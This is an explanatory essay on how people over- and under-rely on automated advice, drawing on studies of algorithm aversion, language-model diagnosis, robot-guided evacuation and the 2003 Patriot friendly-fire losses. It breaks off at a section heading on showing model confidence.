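When a nurse has just examined a patient, a repeat alert with a 4 per cent chance of being right may fall below the action threshold, and she would then have good reason to carry on working. The Hopkins clinicians were not dismissing alerts at random, since they confirmed real alerts nearly three times as often as false ones.

Still, clinicians dismissed 29 per cent of the alerts they assessed for patients who had sepsis, and did so more often when key symptoms were absent. In some of those patients the symptoms may not have developed yet, which is when an early warning is most useful.

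False alarms can also delay the response to real ones. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms despite the false ones, but they took about four times as long. The delay of a second or so didn't matter for a gauge in a laboratory, but busy pilots in the drone experiment took 16 seconds to look. A similar delay on an emergency call would be nearly as long as the Copenhagen model's lead over the dispatchers.

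Ignoring an alarm is most dangerous when a person has no other evidence and could respond easily. A family woken by a tornado warning at night cannot see the storm. Suppose that one warning in four is followed by a tornado in the warned area, and that such a tornado hits one in 100 homes there. The family's home then has a one in 400 chance of being hit. They should go to the basement if its protection in a direct hit is worth more to them than the roughly 200 hours they would spend there over 400 half-hour warnings. Most people would accept that trade, even if they knew that three out of four warnings were false. A family in a mobile home, who would have to drive to a shelter through the storm, has a harder decision.

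## Why people hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person

A nurse who ignores an alarm because most of its alerts are false may be judging it correctly. If she would act on the same warning from a colleague who was wrong just as often, she is showing algorithm aversion. Experiments have found this aversion mostly in people who have seen a machine make mistakes, who must choose between its judgement and their own, or who think a machine should not make the decision. In other circumstances, people prefer the machine.

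### A language model compared with hospital doctors

Rejecting a machine's advice does the most harm when the machine is more accurate than the person, which has long been common. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed people by 10 per cent on average. Those algorithms mostly combined a few measurements, whereas language models can now work from a patient's written notes.

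*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors, using the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient at three moments: arrival, the first examination by a doctor, and admission to the hospital. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. One said they couldn't tell whether the model or a doctor had written 84 per cent of the lists, and the other said the same of 94 per cent.

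| Lists with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On arrival** | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| **At first examination** | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| **On admission** | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived and the least information was available, the model was right about 51 of them, the first doctor about 42 and the second about 38. By the time patients were admitted, the model's lead over the first doctor had shrunk to two patients. The KIOS public radio report *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung whose symptoms were getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus.

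The comparison is small, and the two doctors, who specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, worked from text without seeing the patients. The scorers agreed on a list's score only 54 per cent of the time. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and what to do immediately, before they have a diagnosis. On a separate set of teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 did not list significantly more of the dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses than doctors did. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), made a bolder claim, and the published title drops the word "superhuman".

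Other researchers made similar objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, who studies machine learning, thought the press release was too optimistic in claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Wei Xing, a mathematician, pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The model could have done badly with elderly patients, for instance, and still had the best average.

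OpenAI has since replaced o1 with newer models, which may do better. But even a model with o1's lead over doctors would miss the diagnosis for about one in three patients on arrival. A doctor who used it would often see it fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, seeing an algorithm make mistakes turned people against it, even though it forecast better than a person.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

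Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people recruited through a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some began by making 15 practice predictions, some saw a statistical model make 15, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students.

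The model's predictions were off by about 22 percentile places on average, and the participants' by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen both sets of predictions were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen the model's predictions. The published test results imply a gap of up to about 40 percentage points.

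The gap was smaller in other versions of the experiment. It was up to about 24 points when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and about 13 to 16 points in two experiments where the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. The model made only about half as much error as people in the ranking task, so a large advantage reduced the aversion but did not remove it.

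Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model predict more accurately. Even the people who saw the model do better chose it less often than those who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not significant in one of the four experiments that tested it.

In the first experiment, participants who had seen no predictions had more confidence in the model than in themselves, with average ratings of 3.04 and 2.70 out of 5. Confidence in the model was lower, at 2.49, among those who had seen only the model's predictions. Those who had seen only their own predictions rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

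Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. A prediction earned money only if it fell within five percentile places of the truth, and the model's predictions were that close less than one time in five. The participants had been told that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, so its misses may have surprised them more than their own did. But lost confidence does not explain why they bet on the less accurate forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, particularly after they had seen the model perform.

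Machines' errors may damage trust so much because people expect machines to be nearly perfect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of an army training area, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation also made them rely on the aid more when that was not warranted. Dzindolet's group had earlier called this expectation a "perfect automation schema". People who expect a machine to work every time notice and remember when it doesn't.

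People's confidence in their own predictions also affects whether they choose the model. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment, some participants earned a bonus for any prediction within 20 places of the truth, while others had to be within five. The first group was more confident in its own predictions (3.20 compared with 2.67) and chose the model less often, though it was no less confident in the model. A dispatcher may therefore be most inclined to overrule an alert when a call seems easy, even though a call can seem easy because the caller has left something out.

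The same preference for human judgement may make organisations' forecasts less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made smaller or fewer errors. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because firms that use algorithms may also be better run in other ways.

### Moral decisions and unusual patients

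Some people object to a machine before it has made any mistake. Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies about machines that make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred a human to decide, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. The objection persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, so greater accuracy alone would not overcome it. Limiting the machine to giving advice weakened the objection but did not remove it.

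How far people in an emergency service hold a model to a stricter standard than a person depends on what the model does. Whether a patient's heart has stopped is a factual question, but deciding which of two patients should get the only free ambulance is partly a moral one. A dispatcher could accept a model's estimate that one patient is more likely to die and still think a person should decide who gets the ambulance.

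Patients also object that a machine will treat them as an average case, which Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call *uniqueness neglect*. They offered students a free stress assessment and told them the provider's past accuracy. Forty per cent signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with 26 per cent when it was a computer with the same record. Resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who thought themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for someone else, or when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

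The worry that a model will fail unusual people has some basis. The Copenhagen model missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke with a heavy dialect. A patient with an unusual illness may also resemble few of the cases a model has learnt from, though a doctor has seen few such patients too. But feeling unusual is a poor guide to whether a model will fail, because what makes a person feel different, such as her personality, may have nothing to do with her illness.

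Longoni and colleagues' findings suggest that patients would object less to an alert on a dispatcher's screen than to a machine that answered the phone. The alert only advises the dispatcher, and most callers would never know about it. If so, the dispatcher is the person most likely to resist it.

### How much safer a self-driving car must be

Surveys about self-driving cars show how much stricter the standard for machines can be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging the risk from self-driving cars and others the risk from human-driven cars. They compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted and calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. To be broadly acceptable to half of the respondents, self-driving cars would have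 to reduce the current risk by a factor of about 100.

In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, the tolerable level would mean 8,000 to 10,000 deaths a year if every car drove itself, and the broadly acceptable level would mean about 400. Someone who insisted on the broadly acceptable level would reject cars that could save 30,000 people a year.

A similar standard would also rule out the Copenhagen model. Dispatchers missed 22.5 per cent of cardiac arrests during the trial period. To miss only a quarter or a fifth as many, a model would need a sensitivity of 94 to 96 per cent. The Copenhagen model's sensitivity was 85 per cent. This is only an illustration, since people may demand less of a model that advises a dispatcher than of a car that drives them.

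Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people to test two explanations for these demands, algorithm aversion and the *better-than-average effect*, which is people's tendency to think they drive more safely than others. Both made people reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe, and both proved hard to overcome.

The better-than-average effect can produce a strict standard even in someone who has nothing against machines. Suppose the average driver has ten crashes per million miles and one driver believes she would have six. A self-driving car that has eight is safer than the average driver, but she would consider it more dangerous than driving herself. She might be right, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average above most people's crash rate. But drivers who overestimate their own skill will turn down cars that would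 make them safer. A dispatcher who hears that a model outperforms "the average dispatcher" can reason the same way, with about the same risk of being wrong.

Newer surveys have found only a small change in trust as robotaxis have spread through American cities. The American Automobile Association reported in 2025 that 13 per cent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. About six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. The survey measured trust and fear, so it does not show whether the fourfold or fivefold safety margin that Liu and colleagues calculated has shrunk.

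People may also demand more safety in a survey than they would in practice. A respondent can ask for a car that is 100 times as safe without giving anything up, whereas a passenger who refuses a robotaxi has to find another way home. A dispatcher is even less able to wait for a better model, because she must decide what to do with the alert she has.

### Who takes the blame

When a dispatcher follows a wrong alert or overrides a right one, other people judge her decision after they know how it turned out. Anticipating that judgement could change what she does. Let *F* be the blame she expects for following a wrong alert and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would follow an alert when its probability of being right, *p*, satisfied

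*p* > *F*/(*F* + *O*).

A dispatcher who wants to minimise blame has a threshold for responding to an alert, calculated like the action threshold but with blame in place of harm to patients. If finding one cardiac arrest is worth ten needless responses, the action threshold is a 9.1 per cent chance of an arrest. If the dispatcher expects equal blame for either error, she will wait until the chance is above 50 per cent and leave some patients without help. If she expects 50 times as much blame for overriding a correct alert as for a needless response, she will respond at 2 per cent and send ambulances that do more harm than good.

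Most of the evidence on how people assign blame in these cases concerns doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants considered a doctor who accepted advice to give standard treatment less liable than one who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability.

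People can judge a mistake more harshly when the person who made it ignored a warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had people act as jurors in a case where a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The radiologist made the same error in every version of the case, but about 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, about 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too.

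A dispatcher who overlooks a cardiac arrest is in a similar position. If the log shows that she ignored a correct alert, an investigator might ask why, and the patient who died will be much more vivid than the 50 or so false alerts her colleagues ignored that month. Following a false alert usually results in a wasted ambulance journey. This difference should push her towards following alerts, so fear of blame doesn't obviously explain what happened in Copenhagen, though it could have made some dispatchers resent the alert.

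Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor may therefore worry that relying on a machine makes her look less competent. A dispatcher probably worries less about this when her employer has put the alert on her screen, because she did not ask for it.

People tend to blame the human more when a person and a machine share a task. In a study by Awad and colleagues (2020), participants blamed the automated system less than the human driver for crashes in which both had made a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety operator, whose job was to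 watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

These findings seem to conflict with the surveys about self-driving cars, in which people are stricter with the machine, because the two concern different judgements. People in the surveys said which risks they would accept in advance, while people in the studies of blame judged who was responsible for a particular harm. People who demand near perfection from a model may still hold the dispatcher responsible when the model fails.

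### When people prefer the machine

In some experiments, people show the opposite of aversion and give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) call this *algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. Everyone saw the same number, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The first group moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice, and the second moved 30 per cent. The pattern also appeared when people predicted which songs would be popular and how attractive one person would find another.

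Logg and colleagues' finding that people prefer advice from an algorithm does not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants were also more confident in the model before they saw its results. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without learning whether earlier advice had been right. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, as participants did in most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

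Research on language models suggests that people can like a machine's advice and still rate it lower when they know where it came from. Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare answers from a chatbot and from doctors to 195 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. Without knowing who had written each answer, the professionals preferred the chatbot's in 79 per cent of comparisons. Reis and colleagues (2024) showed people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed author. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that an AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it.

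Doctors who know they are using a language model respond to it inconsistently. Brodeur and colleagues report results from two earlier experiments with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| Median score | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis (six cases)** | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| **Managing treatment (five cases)** | 42% | 41% | 34% |

On the diagnostic cases, doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them by 18 points. They may have distrusted it or asked it poor questions. On the treatment cases, doctors who could use the model scored almost as well as the model did. Xing thinks they may have unconsciously deferred to it. The scores alone can't confirm this, because doctors could reach a similar total by getting different questions right than the model did. Distrust and deference could both occur in the same profession, and perhaps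 in the same doctor on different cases.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm seems to depend partly on the type of task and on how much control they have. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In his later work, Dietvorst found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

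| | Aversion is more likely | Preference is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience** | The person has seen the machine make mistakes | She has not seen its results |
| **Alternative** | Her own judgement | Another person's judgement |
| **Task** | A moral or subjective decision | A question with a factual answer |
| **Control** | The machine decides alone | She can adjust or reject its answer |
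| **Expertise** | She does the task professionally | She has little experience of it |

A dispatcher who receives a cardiac-arrest alert may be more willing to rely on it because the question is factual and she makes the final decision, but less willing because she has seen many false alerts, does the task for a living, and would otherwise use her own judgement.

### Volunteers and trained responders

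Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, with no training in the task and only a few dollars at stake. Experts may be harder to persuade. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, professionals who made forecasts for a living gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so they may have been overconfident rather than averse to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which knowledge of a subject also made people rely less on a formula and perform worse.

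Professional scepticism about AI does not always affect decisions. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors advice about chest X-rays, all of it written by human experts, but told some of the doctors that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, while doctors in internal and emergency medicine did not. Both groups made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried, so the radiologists' scepticism evidently did little to protect them.

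Trained responders can also have better reasons than volunteers to trust themselves. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, every participant would have done better on average by choosing the model. In Copenhagen, only about 3 per cent of the alerts that contradicted a dispatcher's judgement were right. A dispatcher who ignored such an alert might have ignored the same warning from a colleague with the same record, so her decision does not necessarily show an aversion to algorithms.

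A trial could separate the two explanations by having a colleague of the same rank pass on half of the model's alerts to dispatchers as her own suspicion, while the other half appear on the screen. If dispatchers acted on her warnings more often than on identical ones on the screen, they would be applying a stricter standard to the machine. A colleague would be a fairer comparison than a supervisor, whose authority could also affect how dispatchers respond.

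## Relying on a machine too much when time is short

People who reject good advice from a machine may also accept bad advice from it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Physicians who were wrong at first failed to take CORA's advice 36 per cent of the time when it was right, and those who were right at first gave up their correct answer 35 per cent of the time when CORA was wrong.

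The same group therefore relied on CORA too little when its advice was correct and too much when it was wrong. They still followed correct advice nearly twice as often as wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Researchers divide automation bias into *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. A dispatcher makes an error of commission if she sends a full cardiac-arrest response because of an alert, even though the caller has said the patient is talking.

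Blank screens do not seem to have led the Copenhagen dispatchers into errors of omission. When the system hid its alerts, they recognised a slightly larger share of the arrests that the model flagged than they had in 2014, before they had any alerts. That share should have fallen if they had come to depend on the alerts. The comparison is rough because the trial excluded some calls.

### A faulty robot in a staged fire

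In the best-known experiment on overreliance in an emergency, Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the research was about (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in by.

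The main experiment had 26 participants. On the way to the conference room, the robot performed badly for half of them; a hidden researcher could steer it into the wrong room or around in circles. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency.

In smaller tests with the other volunteers, some saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say that it had broken down, yet they still followed it when the alarm sounded. Participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

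All 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot perform badly still followed it, but with so few people, a standard calculation can't rule out that as many as a quarter of people would refuse. Following the robot also may not have been a mistake, since it pointed to a real exit and the way back was full of smoke. A robot that takes a poor route to a conference room could still have the right exit in its memory. The choice involving the dark room is better evidence of overreliance, but fewer people faced it.

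According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues suggested that participants in the staged emergency may have known they were in no real danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. Either the urgency or the presence of a real robot in the hallway could explain the difference.

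Later studies of robot-guided evacuation have addressed different questions. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either a robot or a crowd running towards another exit, and most followed the crowd. People in an unfamiliar building may follow whatever guidance is available, from a machine or not. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people in a physical evacuation to predict how evacuees move. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the effects of people's attitudes to automation and of the robot's human-like features as still speculative. Its researchers used virtual reality partly because realistic emergencies are so hard to stage in person.

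### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments with doctors are more informative about trained responders, and the researchers know which advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

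*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

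The table compares accuracy in these two studies and in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. The figures for CORA are calculated from the published counts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists** | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Mammograms: moderately experienced** | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Mammograms: very experienced** | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
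| **Skin questions that CORA got right** | 73% | 90% | – |
| **Skin questions that CORA got wrong** | 52% | – | 34% |
| **Written cases with ChatGPT-4o** | – | 84.9% | About 62% |

The last figure is an estimate. Physicians who received some wrong recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent over all six cases. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with correct advice, they must have scored about 62 per cent on the remaining three.

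CORA improved the physicians' accuracy overall, from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, because it was usually right. But on the questions it got wrong, they would have done better without it. These effects are harder to separate in the mammogram study. Some of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may reflect the help they got from correct suggestions, so the drop may overstate the harm done by wrong ones.

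In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience also helped the radiologists in the mammogram study, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

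Doctors may read an image correctly and still act on a machine's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee doctors read breast images alongside misleading risk estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they changed the treatment plan to match the wrong estimate. A researcher who measured only whether they had rated the images correctly would have missed this.

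A wrong answer can be more persuasive when evidence appears to support it. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but physicians who were already persuaded by the answer might have read its citations more generously.

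This happened without a severe shortage of time. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes per case, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

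The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the Tornado accident. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply and fired.

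The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery could send encrypted identification queries, but it did not have the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

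Patriot's criteria for classifying a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply to an identification query. The query seemed to confirm the classification, but the crew were only rechecking one of the facts it was based on, so the same fault led both the machine and the crew to the wrong conclusion.

The Tornado case only partly fits the usual definition of automation bias. The crew had almost no evidence that the aircraft was friendly, so there was little for them to ignore. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry placed more weight on the system around the crew. It criticised classification criteria that were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and training that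 taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but not to recognise false alarms.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, examines both losses of friendly aircraft. Patriot had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, nine of them ballistic missiles and two of them friendly aircraft. This overall record is a poor guide to how far to trust a warning of an anti-radiation missile, because none of the nine correct engagements involved one.

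Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Hawley reports that operators' training did not cover this, and that the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to trust it without question. He warns against blaming the operators too much, who did what they were trained to do.

### Why people stop checking

Heavy workload is one reason people rely on a machine too much, because checking its output takes time and attention they need for other work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. In those cases, the cause may be that the answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer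 to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

Sometimes a person has nothing to check the machine against. A dispatcher can ask the caller another question, but a Patriot crew could not see the Tornado for themselves. A second source of information helps only if it can be right when the machine is wrong. If a caller's poor description leads the model to miss a cardiac arrest, a dispatcher who relies on the same description could easily miss it too.

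A long run without errors also gives people less reason to check. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and the operators in Muir and Moray's simulated dairy watched the automation less closely the more they trusted it. A short record without errors can be misleading, because a system that fails on average once in every 100 uses has a 37 per cent chance of getting through its first 100 without a failure.

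People who let a machine do the work may lose the skill they need to catch its errors. Hawley describes how automation gradually turned Patriot operators into supervisors, while their training still consisted largely of rote drills. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. This is better evidence that crews never learned this skill than that they lost it, but the result is similar. Crews may have felt ready for combat because they had mastered the routines, but those routines did not prepare them for cases the machine got wrong.

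Dispatchers could lose their skill at recognising cardiac arrests because they use it so rarely. In the 16 months of the Copenhagen trial, the model processed calls about roughly 17 cardiac arrests per dispatcher and missed 15 per cent of them. If dispatchers saw every alert and came to wait for one, each would have to recognise an arrest without help only about twice a year, which is very little practice for the calls the model misses. Whether dispatchers would lose skill this way is unknown, since the trial did not test it.

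### Does time pressure always increase reliance?

Some experiments suggest that people rely on a machine more when they have little time to think. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and those under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable, so greater reliance is not always overreliance.

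Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

But the countdown did not make harmful changes of mind more common. In 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, both with and without the countdown, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it, though each average comes from only 19 estimates. Some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI, so the 7 per cent may overstate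 the AI's influence.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, got different results from two versions of a puzzle in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. In the first, 159 people worked alternately with and without a timer. When the AI's advice appeared before they had answered, they repeated its wrong or second-best answers 51 per cent of the time without the timer and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, 316 people each worked either with a timer throughout or without one, and the timer significantly increased this overreliance.

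The difference may come from the design, because people in the first experiment who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which would hide the timer's effect. This suggests that emergency responders could carry habits from busy shifts into quiet ones.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found people rely on automation less when time is critical. Time pressure can also make people worse at deciding when to accept advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject an aid's choice of vehicle for a mission. Participants made more mistakes in using the advice with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, even when the aid showed more of its reasoning.

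Time pressure therefore does not always increase reliance. People in a hurry may choose whatever takes the least effort, which would explain most of these results. Accepting a recommendation is easiest when it appears before they have begun to think, but if they are already busy with something else, it may be easier to carry on with that. A Copenhagen dispatcher questioning a caller had to interrupt her own plan to act on an alert, while a person facing a smoke-filled hallway had only to walk where the robot pointed. Nobody has tested this explanation across such different emergencies.

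### Why a more accurate system can make errors harder to catch

Suppose a doctor decides between two diagnoses and is right 80 per cent of the time. She works with a model whose errors are independent of hers. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Model's errors | Cases where they disagree | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
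| 70% | 300 | 380 | 240 (63%) |
| 90% | 100 | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 99% | 10 | 206 | 8 (4%) |

She should defer to the strongest model unless she has unusually good evidence in a particular case, even though she would then accept eight errors she had noticed. Her deference would be reasonable, but an investigator who looked only at one of those eight patients might call it automation bias.

Real errors are harder to catch than the table implies, because people and models often find the same cases difficult. Physicians working alone correctly answered 73 per cent of the questions that CORA got right, but only 52 per cent of those it got wrong. As developers eliminate the obvious mistakes, a larger share of those that remain may look right to an expert.

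A more accurate model can still do less harm. In 1,000 cases, the doctor who always defers makes 100 errors with the 90 per cent model and ten with the 99 per cent one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. Adopting the wrong prediction led pathologists into error in 12 of these. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, or 12.5 per cent, and physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of them. The pathologists' model therefore did less harm overall, and a smaller share of its errors misled anyone, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

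The danger is greatest when the model's accuracy falls without the user noticing. A doctor who has learnt to defer to a model that is right 99 per cent of the time will keep deferring if a new kind of patient lowers its accuracy to 70 per cent. She would then make 300 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 200 if she had worked alone. If she had also lost some of her skill, switching the model off would not immediately bring her errors back down to 200.

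## Methods for bringing reliance into line with accuracy

A doctor who defers to a very accurate model needs a way to notice cases the model handles badly. Designers can give her more information about each answer, make her think about the case before she sees the answer, train her on the model's weaknesses, or decide in advance which cases the model should handle. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on people with time to think, so a method that works in an experiment may still be too slow for a dispatcher.

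### Showing how confident the model is

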